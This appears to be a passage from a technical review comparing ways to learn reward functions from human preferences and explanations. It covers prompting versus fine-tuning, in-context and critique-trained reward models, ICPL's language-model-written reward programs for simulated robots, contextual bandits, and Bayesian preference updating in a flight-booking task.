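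A reward learner could make the same mistake. After training on "a stubborn negotiator repeats her offers", it may still fail to infer that a negotiator is stubborn when she repeats an offer.

The advantage of prompting was smaller on some of the other datasets, which used made-up words such as "glon" and "yomp":

| Training material | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 celebrity descriptions | Name the person described | Prompting nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
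| 100 comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), each repeated ten times | Reverse the comparison | Prompting somewhat better |
| 69 pairs of statements ("All glon are yomp. All troff are glon.") | Draw the conclusion | Prompting much better |
| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects | Reverse facts and combine them | Prompting moderately better |
| The same articles | Draw conclusions about categories that the articles mention in only one fact | Both poor, prompting barely better |

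The two versions did not always contain the same text. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model did worse with very long prompts. Many facts appeared in more than one document, so the prompt left out less than seven-eighths of the information.

With Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, ordinary fine-tuning beat prompting on some tests, including the one that required combining facts from the articles. With both models, fine-tuning often beat prompting after a language model had expanded the training material. The language model rephrased and reversed each sentence, for example turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". Given the whole dataset, it also wrote out what followed from each document. Fine-tuning on the original and added text closed the gap with prompting on the celebrity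 test and often overtook prompting on the articles.

The expanded material contained no outside facts, since nobody outside the experiment had written about trillips. So the prompted model's advantage did not come from having more information. It could draw conclusions from the text when asked a question, while the fine-tuned model did well only when its training text already stated those conclusions. The same method of writing out conclusions before training might help a language model learn a reward function. It could take three explained negotiations, write out what each explanation implies for other cases, and train on the result.

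Prompting also depended on familiar words. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the prompted model did much worse, even though the facts had the same structure. Kwon and colleagues' prompt used a familiar word, "stubborn", for the style, which hints at the rule. A meaningless name would remove that hint, but it might also make the examples harder for the model to use, so either change could explain a drop in accuracy.

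The answers in all of these tests follow logically from the training text. A preference has to be generalised from cases that don't fully determine it, so prompting may have a larger or smaller advantage for preferences.

### Which part of an explanation helps

Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment on learning a procedure from worked examples, which is closer to learning a rule from labelled cases. They invented an operation that resembles differentiation in calculus. For example, it turns b^x into x^b and "sin" into "meep", and it has further rules for sums and products. The model had to apply the operation to combinations of functions it had not seen together.

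With only a few examples, prompting generally did better than fine-tuning. More examples hardly changed the prompted model's score but steadily improved the fine-tuned model's. If the same is true for preferences, a prompted reward model would do better at first, and a supervised one would catch up as labels accumulated.

The researchers then added a short remark before each answer in the fine-tuning data, such as "This looks like an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric function." The remarks improved the model trained on eight examples and had less effect with four. To find out why, the researchers changed the remarks in several ways:

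| Change to the remarks | Did they still help? |
|---|---|
| Placed after the answer instead of before it | No |
| Replaced by unrelated statements about mathematics | No |
| Key words replaced by nonsense words, used consistently | No |
| Key words replaced by neutral labels such as "Operation A" | No |
| Written by a language model instead of a program | No, though nobody had refined its prompt |

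The remarks therefore had to describe the problem in terms the model had already learned. Extra text about mathematics was not enough, and neither was a consistent label that grouped similar problems. The remarks stopped helping when they came after the answer, so they may have worked by teaching the model to classify each new problem at test time before answering it.

Kwon and colleagues' explanations need similar controls, because comparing accuracy with and without them shows that they helped but not how. One control would attach "because she repeatedly suggested the same proposal" to the wrong negotiation. The model could still learn from this sentence that repetition matters, so if accuracy did not fall, the model must have relied on the sentence's topic rather than its connection to the example. An irrelevant sentence of the same length would show whether extra text helps by itself.

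### Preferences in the prompt or in the weights

Reward models usually can't make use of examples in their prompt. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained one to do so in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. During training, the prompt included between 1 and 16 preference comparisons before each pair of answers the model had to judge. After training, its weights stayed fixed, and new comparisons in the prompt could change its judgements.

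The model produces two numbers for each answer, a utility u and a confidence s. As in the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(u_A − u_B). The two confidences determine how sure the model is of that probability. A penalty in the training loss pulls the belief towards complete uncertainty, and it weakens as the number of examples N grows. For a pair whose preferred answer is known, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is:

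(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

λ controls the strength of the penalty. The researchers chose λ = 0.1, which makes the target 92% with one example and 99% with eight, so the model learns to make more cautious predictions when it has seen fewer examples.

Hong and colleagues tested the model on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model must choose between a good answer and a flawed one. The prompt contained comparisons from the same area, such as chat or maths.

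| Comparisons in the prompt | Average accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% |
| 4 | 65.7% |
| 16 | 67.4% |
| 64 | 70.8% |
| None, conventional Bradley–Terry reward model | 70.2% |
| None, Qwen3-4B prompted as a judge | 70.3% |

The examples clearly helped, but the model needed 64 of them to match models that had seen none. RM-Bench measures preference for ordinary good answers, a standard that a conventional reward model has already learned from its training data. Adding the same comparisons to a conventional reward model's prompt did not help, so a model has to learn how to use examples before it can benefit from them.

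The examples mattered more when the researchers reversed the labels, so that the more harmful or dishonest answer counted as better. Their model followed the reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy, which a reward model with a fixed standard cannot do. Prior knowledge can't explain this result, since it would push the judgements the other way. However, a model that already knows the usual standard only has to detect that the labels contradict it, which takes one bit of information. Learning a standard that nobody has written about would be much harder.

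Hong and colleagues did not report fine-tuning the conventional model on the same 64 comparisons in their main tests, so we can't tell whether putting them in the prompt was the best way to use them. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) comes closer to that test. Its method uses a few labelled examples to steer a language model's internal activations (the intermediate results of its calculations) without changing its weights. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it did about as well on a reward benchmark as fine-tuning with 130 examples. This suggests that weight updates are not essential at that scale, but steering activations also differs from putting examples in a prompt.

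*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares methods that use a person's past preference comparisons to predict which of two new answers that person would prefer. Some methods put the comparisons, or a written summary of them, in the prompt, while others use them to adjust the model's weights. The paper argues that the prompt alone is insufficient and that the model should also train on the user's history. The users were simulated, some by combining existing reward models in different proportions, so they were probably more consistent than real people.

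No one has established how many comparisons fine-tuning needs to overtake prompting for one person's preferences. Lampinen and colleagues note that fine-tuning often needs hundreds to thousands of examples to generalise well, but that range comes from other tasks. The number probably also depends on the preference. Two or three examples in a prompt may be enough to convey a familiar idea such as politeness, while an unusual combination of conditions may require so many labels that fine-tuning works as well as prompting.

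### Scores compared with written critiques

A supervised reward model can be scalar, meaning it outputs only a score, or generative, meaning it writes a critique of the answers before giving its verdict, as a prompted judge often does. Comparing the two on the same dataset helps separate the benefit of reasoning in words from the benefit of human explanations.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons of language model answers from over 6,400 annotators. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and each justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained scalar and generative models on these preferences. They report that the best generative model beat the best scalar model on both benchmarks, but the two models compared on JudgeBench had trained on different parts of the data. The table compares models with the same training data.

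| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5% | 82.7% | 68.9% | 75.1% |
| English parts only | 79.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| Multilingual part only | 82.4% | 84.2% | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| HelpSteer2, an older dataset | 77.3% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 72.0% |

The generative models did better in seven of the eight comparisons, by 1.8 to 6.2 percentage points. Their advantage on RM-Bench came almost entirely from maths and programming. Trained on all of HelpSteer3, the generative model scored 91.4% on maths and 75.0% on code, compared with 82.7% and 66.1% for the scalar model. The two were level on chat, and the generative model was slightly worse on safety. Among models trained on the multilingual part, the generative one was 9 points worse on chat.

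Writing helps most with maths and code, probably because a judge can check those answers step by step. Judging whether a negotiator seems respectful may depend less on calculation, so these gains are weak evidence that a written critique would improve a model of someone's taste.

The comparison also has an important flaw, because the two kinds of reward model had the same labels but different pretraining. The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Critique-writing failed with that model, so the critique-writing models started from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which had already been trained to reason before answering. Some of the advantage in maths may come from starting with a reasoning model.

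Wang and colleagues raised the generative scores further by averaging 32 critiques per answer, which brought the model trained on all the data to 84.0% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench. A single critique already takes over 100 times as much computation as a scalar score, which is a serious drawback when an agent needs a reward for every attempt.

### Training on the reasons people give

Generative reward models usually learn only from whether their final verdict matches the human label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that this teaches judgement poorly, because a model can guess the right verdict for the wrong reason. In one example, a person prefers answer A about the French Revolution because answer B contains historical errors. The model also picks A, but writes that both answers are accurate and that A is better organised,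 and it receives the same reward as it would for a correct critique.

Suppose a model finds the real reason in 60% of pairs, where it always picks the right answer, and guesses in the other 40%. Half of the guesses will be right, so 80% of its verdicts are correct, but a quarter of those correct verdicts rest on a bad critique. If it had to guess among 1,000 possible answers to a maths problem, lucky guesses would make up less than 0.1% of its correct answers. Wang and colleagues found rates similar to those in the first example. The critique was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a smaller model trained on labels.

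Their method therefore also rewards the model for giving the same reasons as a person. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the main points from the human critique and from the model's critique and counts how many match. The similarity score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's points that the person also made) with recall (the share of the person's points that the model found):

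F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If the person made two points and the model makes three, two of which match, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If only one matches, F1 is 0.4. The model then receives this reward:

- −1 if its output has the wrong format
- 0 if its verdict is wrong
- 1 if its verdict is right but F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if its verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5, where λ is a number between 0 and 1

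The model writes eight critiques for each pair, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. When all eight verdicts are right, the model learns nothing from the pair under label-only training, because every critique gets the same reward. With the bonus, it can still learn which critiques gave the best reasons.

The choice of score also affects the model's behavior. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the model learned to list as many complaints as possible. Even when they rewarded F1, it began repeating the same criticism in long training runs, so they told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition.

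Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. In an earlier test, giving a bonus only on pairs with critiques had made the model worse than training on labels alone. So the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus for the remaining pairs, and kept updating it as the critiques changed. In a test where half of the pairs had human critiques, predicting the bonus for the rest worked about as well as having critiques for every pair.

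The most informative experiment compared training with and without the bonus, keeping the starting model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B), labels and training settings the same. The table shows the accuracy of both versions on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Labels only | Labels and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 71.3% | 73.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | 54.4% | 57.6% |
| SCAN-HPD | 67.1% | 68.2% |
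| HREF | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| LitBench | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| WQ-LMArena | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| WPB | 53.3% | 55.2% |
| Average | 61.6% | 63.4% |

Critiques helped on every benchmark, by 1.9 percentage points on average. The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which would make the gain 3.2 points, but its seven individual scores don't average to 64.8%.

Training on labels helped about five times as much as the critiques. Before any of this training, the same 7B model averaged 52.1% when prompted as a judge without examples, and training on labels added 9.4 points. So when labels are plentiful, a supervised model clearly beats a simple prompt to the same language model. However, a stronger model can make up for the lack of this training. GPT-5 averaged 74.6% from a prompt alone, above every trained reward model in the comparison.

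A reward model trained on critiques can also score lower than a conventional one. Skywork-Reward, an 8B scalar model, averaged 68.7%, while the 7B model trained on critiques averaged 63.4%. The two had different starting models and training data, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of critiques.

The critiques made a larger difference when the reward models were put to use. The researchers trained a language model with each reward model and had four other language models compare the results. The one trained with the critique-based reward model won 52% of the time and lost 39%, with the rest mostly ties. Another test used programming problems, which need no judge because the code either works or fails. The language model solved 77.1% of them by itself. When the label-only reward model chose among eight attempts, the score fell to 75.0%, but with the reward model trained on critiques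 it rose to 86.0%. Reward models that differ by two points in labelling accuracy can evidently differ much more in which answers they favour.

Besides human language, the method added GPT-5 mini's judgments about which points in each critique were important and whether they matched. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-5 mini's knowledge. Training with critiques from other pairs, scored in the same way, would help to separate this effect from that of the critiques' content.

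### The comparison that is missing

These experiments suggest that the value of an explanation depends heavily on how many labels come with it. Removing the explanation lowered the score of Kwon and colleagues' prompted model by 31.67 points when it had a single example, while adding critiques raised the score of a model with 164,062 labels by only 1.9 points. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but we would expect a difference in this direction, since a model can infer many of the reasons from a very large number of labels.

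Pretraining probably accounts for much of the rest of the original gap. PReF's success with 15 comparisons supports this, but nobody has measured the share. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that the prompt itself also gives an advantage when the learner must draw new conclusions from a small amount of text, though this advantage shrank or reversed with a smaller model and with expanded training material.

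To settle this, an experiment would have to give one pretrained language model the same people's judgements, explanations and task description, once in the prompt and once as fine-tuning data. It would repeat this with 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples to find where one method overtakes the other. Versions without explanations, with explanations attached to the wrong examples, and with a meaningless name for the preference would show what the text contributes. If fine-tuning did as well as prompting with three explained examples, the advantage that Kwon and colleagues found would come from pretraining and the explanations rather than from prompting itself.

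## How many human comparisons does each approach need to train an agent?

An agent that learns from comparisons needs new ones as its behaviour changes. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICPL* that earlier work needed over 10,000 labelled comparisons to learn a reward even for pressing a button. They attribute this to reward models that start with no knowledge of the task. In their method, In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL), a language model writes the reward function as a program, and a person's choices are used to improve it.

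### Five rounds of reward programs

In the main experiments the language model was GPT-4. Each round works as follows:

1. The prompt describes the task in words, such as making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible, and includes code that lists what the robot can observe and do. GPT-4 writes six reward programs and replaces any that don't run.
2. A separate agent trains on each program by reinforcement learning.
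3. A person watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst.
4. The two chosen programs go back into the prompt as a good and a bad example, with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. The prompt also contains these records for the good programs of earlier rounds, and a second language model's description of how each good program differed from the one before.
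5. GPT-4 writes six new programs, starting from the good one.

After five rounds, the person compares the five winners and picks the final agent.

Yu and colleagues count one query each time a person compares two videos. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four, so each round takes nine and five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners takes another four, which makes 49. For K programs per round and N rounds, the total is:

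N · [(K − 1) + (K − 2)] + (N − 1) = (K − 1) · 2N − 1

With K = 6 and N = 5, this is 5 · 10 − 1 = 49.

The human's choices give GPT-4 very little information. Picking a best and a worst out of six has 6 × 5 = 30 possible outcomes, so each round's choice provides at most 4.9 bits. The last round's choice comes too late to affect any program, and the other four provide at most about 20 bits in total, enough to pick one program out of roughly 800,000. Most of a reward program's content must therefore come from the task description, the code, the training records and GPT-4's pretraining.

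The table shows what the feedback changed in an example from the paper's first version, *ICPL* (2024). It gives the weights in the best program of each round for the running humanoid, with a simulated judge making the choices.

| Round | Speed | Closeness to a target speed | Smooth movement | Upright posture | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 5.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | 6.11 |
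| 3 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – | 7.92 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 8.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8.23 |

GPT-4 rewarded speed from the start because the prompt included that goal. In later rounds, it adjusted the balance between the terms, changed some constants inside them and added a reward for staying upright. The task score here is the distance the robot covers, so the prompt more or less contained the hidden reward. GPT-4 still had to find a program that an agent could learn from, which is more a problem of reward design than of reward inference.

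### Nine simulated robots

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with three methods that train a reward model on comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula:

- PrefPPO, from the B-Pref benchmark, asks about pairs of trajectories on which several reward models disagree.
- PEBBLE stores the agent's past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes.
- SURF adds to PEBBLE by letting the reward model label further pairs itself when it is confident.

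All three started without the task description or the code. A program replaced the person. For ICPL, it chose the agents with the highest and lowest task scores, though GPT-4 never saw the scores. For the other methods, it compared trajectories using a more detailed reward that experts had written for each task.

On the two easiest tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball, every method got the top score with 49 comparisons. GPT-4's first programs already worked on both, so a person would have needed only five comparisons to pick the best of six. The table shows the other seven tasks, with the best result of the three trained-reward methods at each number of comparisons. Higher scores are better. For the first two tasks in the table, the score is an error with a minus sign, so 0 is perfect.

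| Task | 49 | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 | ICPL (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (hover at a point) | −0.90 | −0.96 | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| Anymal (four-legged robot, follow commands) | −1.34 | −1.38 | −1.21 | −0.73 | −0.01 |
| Ant (run) | 5.99 | 7.88 | 9.36 | 8.54 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid (run) | 3.67 | 4.31 | 4.08 | 6.16 | 9.23 |
| FrankaCabinet (open a door) | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
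| ShadowHand (turn an object) | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 13.23 |
| AllegroHand (turn an object) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 25.03 |

PEBBLE was the best of the three on six of these tasks with 15,000 comparisons, and SURF was the best on ShadowHand. ICPL outperformed all three at every comparison budget.

The paper claims that ICPL reduces human effort at least 30 times, probably based on dividing 1,500 by 49, which gives 31. The largest number of comparisons tested, 15,000, is 306 times as many as 49, but it still wasn't enough, and a ratio of this kind only makes sense if the slower method eventually succeeds. On both hand tasks, the trained rewards scored about the same with 15,000 comparisons as with 49, so something other than a shortage of comparisons was limiting their scores. One possible cause is that the reward models were trained on whole trajectories, because these varied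 in length. PrefPPO normally compares short segments, which show more precisely where the better behaviour occurred.

Numerical methods can also reduce the number of comparisons needed by using more informative queries. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) added a step that selects such queries to the usual training process. They report that the modified process needed less data both on high-dimensional preference problems and in fine-tuning language models.

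### The run without preferences

Yu and colleagues tested how much GPT-4 could do by itself by having it write the same number of programs, 30 per experiment, without feedback. In the next table, the first column of scores gives the best trained-reward result at any number of comparisons. The last column shows how much of ICPL's lead over that result GPT-4 achieved without feedback.

| Task | Best trained reward | No preferences | ICPL | Share of the lead without feedback |
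|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.23 | −0.04 ± 0.32 | −0.02 ± 0.09 | 90% |
| Anymal | −0.73 | −0.02 ± 0.50 | −0.01 ± 0.35 | 99% |
| Ant | 9.36 | 9.35 ± 2.34 | 12.04 ± 1.69 | 0% |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 ± 1.63 | 9.23 ± 0.93 | 70% |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.86 | 1.00 ± 0.22 | 1.00 ± 0.24 | 100% |
| ShadowHand | 0.32 | 9.48 ± 2.44 | 13.23 ± 1.88 | 71% |
| AllegroHand | 0.28 | 23.88 ± 7.91 | 25.03 ± 3.72 | 95% |

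On ShadowHand, GPT-4 gained 9.16 of the 12.91 points before it received any preference. On Ant, it only matched PEBBLE before feedback, so its whole lead came from the later rounds of feedback and selection. In the other five tasks, it had most or all of its lead without feedback. The claimed saving therefore mainly measures the advantage of starting with a task description, code and a pretrained language model over starting without them. In that respect, it resembles the hundreds of extra labels that Kwon and colleagues' small network needed to match GPT-3.

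"No preferences" still involves some selection, because its score is that of the best program, which the researchers found using the true task score. A person without that score would need 29 comparisons to find the best of 30 agents. ICPL could need no more than that if the person picked only the best agent in each round, with five comparisons in each of five rounds and four more to choose among the winners. One of the paper's tests suggests that picking only the best might work for some tasks. Without the bad examples, the older training records and the descriptions of changes, ICPL scored 11.97 on Ant and 13.66 on ShadowHand, about the same as the full method. On FrankaCabinet, however, it fell from 1.00 to 0.51.

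We also can't attribute all of the remaining gain to preferences. The run without feedback removed both the judge's choices and the training records, and the records may help by themselves. For example, they can reveal to GPT-4 that one term is so large that the others have little effect. A version that returned the records of randomly chosen programs would separate the effect of the choices from that of the records.

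### Eureka, which uses the true score

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method for writing reward programs, provides some evidence about the records. It gave GPT-4 the true task score of each trained agent, so it needed no human judgments. Each search ran for five rounds of 16 programs, with the best program and its training record returning to the prompt, and the researchers repeated the search five times per task. Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 tasks. When Ma and colleagues returned only the task score instead of the full training record, the average result on the nine tasks that Yu and colleagues later used fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 programs also gave better results than 32 programs written at once.

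Yu and colleagues ran Eureka with six programs per round as an approximate upper limit for ICPL. Eureka scored 10.86 on Ant, 11.53 on ShadowHand and 25.25 on AllegroHand, which is close to ICPL given the spread in scores. GPT-4 evidently improved its programs about as well when told which were best and worst as when given their exact scores. But ICPL's simulated judge used those same scores to pick the best and worst, so the close match doesn't show that human preferences could replace them.

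### Selection and computing time

Each score in both tables is the highest from five experiments. A trained-reward method produces one agent per experiment, so its score is the best of five agents, whereas ICPL's is the best of 150. This favours ICPL, but selection alone could hardly explain the difference between 0.32 and 13.23.

The comparison between ICPL and the run without feedback is fairer, because both had 150 agents. Comparing only the best scores may understate how much feedback helped. If results follow a bell curve, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The average experiment on Ant would then have scored about 10.1 with feedback and 6.6 without, a wider gap than between the two best scores. On ShadowHand, the share of the lead that GPT-4 achieved alone would drop from 71% to about 60%. These are rough estimates from five experiments each,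 but they suggest feedback makes poor results rarer.

The number of comparisons also doesn't reflect computing time, which matters because ICPL trains 30 agents while the other methods train one. For the humanoid, the task that needs the most computing, an experiment took 16.4 hours with ICPL, 15.5 with PEBBLE using 49 comparisons, and 1.9 with PrefPPO. ICPL's user also has to wait for six agents to train before giving each round of feedback. When real people gave the feedback, an experiment took two to three days.

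Some methods avoid these training runs. *PROF* (2025) is for agents that cannot practise and have only recorded behaviour to learn from. It ranks reward programs by how often they score an expert's demonstrations above other recordings and noisy copies.

### Trials with people

Five volunteers, one per task, then replaced the simulated judge. Yu and colleagues left out the three tasks that GPT-4 could solve without feedback. They also left out Anymal, because people couldn't tell from a video whether the robot was following its commands.

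| Task | No preferences | Simulated judge | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| AllegroHand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

People's choices improved on the run without preferences by about 18% on average, compared with 27% for the simulated judge. More than half of the 18% comes from the quadcopter, where both errors were already tiny. The average for the other four tasks is about 9%, and the improvement for Humanoid and AllegroHand was only 1%. The test was harder for the volunteers because their result depended on the agents they had picked, not on the one with the highest true score. However, their trials used GPT-4o, a newer model than the GPT-4 version used for the other two columns, so some of the improvement may come from the change of model.

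People can misjudge which of two good agents is better, as happened in one humanoid trial. In the first round, the six agents had true scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. The volunteer correctly rejected the two that mostly spun around, but chose the agent with 4.52 over the one with 5.94 because the robots ran in slightly different directions, which made the slower one look faster. The volunteer's choices in the next four rounds scored 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98, so the programs still improved. A wrong choice between two good agents does little harm when GPT-4 can build on either.

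The last task, making a humanoid jump like a real human, had no scoring rule. GPT-4's programs often produced a robot that left the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other, which didn't look human. In the first round, one volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never got off the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Six such rounds take 59 comparisons by the formula above.

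The researchers then showed 20 other people this jump and the best one from GPT-4's programs without feedback, which a volunteer had picked from five experiments. The first version of *ICPL* reports that 17 of the 20 preferred the jump made with feedback. If people had no preference, a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. This is the best evidence in the paper that preferences convey information that GPT-4 didn't already have, because both prompts asked for a human-like jump and only the feedback showed what the volunteer meant by that. But the vote compared just two videos, so we don't know how reliably the method would produce a better jump. The test also didn't include a trained reward model.

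### Language-model proposals with a fitted reward

A language model can also supply the candidates while a numerical method learns from the comparisons. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, did this for a four-legged robot that should walk in a "happy" or "scared" way. Five numbers determine the reward: the desired speed, the tilt of the body and three numbers for the type of gait. The method has three steps:

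1. GPT-4 receives a description of the behaviour, along with examples of other descriptions and their numbers, and proposes several candidates.
2. The user watches the robot perform them and ranks them.
3. The program fits the five numbers to the ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. To get more training data, it assumes that if one walk is better than another, any short piece of it is better too.

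The researchers had already trained one agent to follow any setting of the five numbers, so they didn't have to retrain it for a new user. Ranking four candidates takes at most five comparisons.

Clark and colleagues first tested five behaviours in simulation. An expert set the target numbers, and a program that knew those targets supplied the rankings. The mean squared error was 0.223 for the combined method, 0.455 with random candidates and 0.821 when GPT-4 set the numbers without any ranking. Eleven people then rated the resulting walks from 1 to 7. The combined method averaged 5.46, random candidates 4.44 and GPT-4 alone 4.33.

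They also included a control that the ICPL experiments lack, in which GPT-4 ranked its own candidates. With the same fitting method, the average rating fell to 3.90. The correct rankings therefore provided information that GPT-4 could not, and they were more useful for GPT-4's proposals than for random walks.

In a final study, five people described behaviours of their own and ranked four candidates for each. The combined method scored 5.5, compared with 3.9 for GPT-4 alone and 4.2 for GPT-4 with further spoken or written corrections. People may find it easier to rank two walks than to say what is wrong with the worse one. The study is very small, though. Clark and colleagues also expect the combined method to need more rankings when the reward has more than a few numbers.

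### When a numerical learner does as well

*When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) examines when a language model is worth its cost and when it isn't in contextual bandit problems, where a learner sees a situation, picks one of several options and finds out the reward of that option only. For example, a film recommender learns how much the user liked the film it suggested, but not how much they would have liked the others. The learner receives a number instead of a comparison, but it still has to work out a hidden reward function from few observations.

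The numerical learners included LinUCB, which estimates a linear reward for each option and adds a bonus where the estimate is uncertain, so that it also tries options with little data. The language-model learners had past rounds in the prompt. Some picked an option directly. Others predicted each option's reward several times, and a program used the average as the reward estimate and the spread to set the bonus, as in LinUCB.

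The table shows regret, or total reward lost, on simulated film recommendations with six hidden rewards. Each column after the first gives the best learner of its kind.

| What the reward depends on | Numerical learner | Language model | Language model without past rounds | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the text | 8.2 | 2.6 | 12.7 | 27.6 |
| A language model's rating | 43.2 | 35.6 | 180.6 | 130.4 |
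| A linear rule on numbers | 36.6 | 54.2 | 220.0 | 256.2 |
| Whether two ID numbers are both odd or both even | 152.8 | 150.0 | 265.2 | 297.2 |
| The same, with squares and cubes | 317.1 | 302.7 | 885.2 | 568.2 |
| Sines, exponentials and prime numbers | 23.0 | 23.2 | 258.6 | 297.5 |

The language model had a clear advantage only when the reward depended on features of the text. It led by about one standard deviation on the second reward, but another language model had set that reward, so the two models may have rated films similarly. The numerical learner did better on the linear rule, and the two approaches nearly tied on the last three rewards.

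Without past rounds, the language model did worse than random choice on two of the six rewards. It could not have learned from pretraining how an arbitrary ID number affects someone's taste in films. In the robot tasks, by contrast, where the prompt described the goal in words, GPT-4 did well before it received any feedback.

A numerical learner can also handle text through an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained network produces for a passage, with similar passages getting similar lists. This gives it some of the benefit of pretraining, which the trained rewards in the ICPL experiments lacked. Berdica and colleagues tested this approach on Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages that the learner must sort into 77 categories, with feedback only on whether each choice was right. LinUCB with embeddings often matched or beat the language-model learners in a small fraction of the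 computing time. It learned fast with lists of 2 to 16 numbers but stopped improving early, while longer lists of up to 768 numbers made it more accurate but required more rounds.

They suggest a two-step test for choosing between the methods:

1. If the reward requires judging what a text means, beyond its similarity to other texts, use a language model. If it depends on numbers or structure, even in a complicated way, a numerical learner is enough.
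2. If that is unclear, run LinUCB with embeddings of different lengths. If a short or medium length already comes close to the language model's accuracy, the language model isn't justified.

The first step is a rule of thumb, and the second requires a language model's result to compare against. The experiments also used models with only 7 or 8 billion weights, which are far weaker than current ones, so a language model may now be worthwhile in more cases. By this test, a numerical learner would suit the salary negotiation if someone had already counted the repeated offers, and a language model would suit it if the employee cared whether a refusal sounded courteous.

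*Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) adds a language model's predicted rewards to a numerical learner's data, and gives them less weight as real observations come in. The predictions helped where the language model had relevant background knowledge, but made results worse when the features had no meaning it could recognise.

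## Do language models revise their estimate of a reward as choices accumulate?

A single accurate estimate could come from good learning or a good prior, so researchers have to check whether a language model's accuracy rises as it sees more evidence. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a task in which a user reveals her preferences one choice at a time.

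### Five rounds of flights

The task comes from the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues, but here the users never describe the flight they want. In each of five rounds, a simulated user and an assistant see three flights, each with a departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one, and the user says whether the recommendation was right and which flight she prefers.

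The hidden reward is a weighted sum of four flight features. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so a weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. There are 5^4 − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all 0. A user's weights stay the same for all five rounds, and she always chooses the flight with the highest reward. After each round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers. Random guessing is right 33% of the time.

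For comparison, they wrote a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users and updates them by Bayes' rule after every choice. It then averages the users' weights, counting more probable users more heavily, and recommends the flight with the highest reward under that average.

To illustrate one update, suppose the user can be only one of two types, both equally likely. A bargain hunter gives price a weight of −1 and ignores everything else. A hurried traveller gives duration a weight of −1 and price a weight of −0.5.

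| Flight | Duration | Price | Bargain hunter's reward | Hurried traveller's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.90 | −0.95 |

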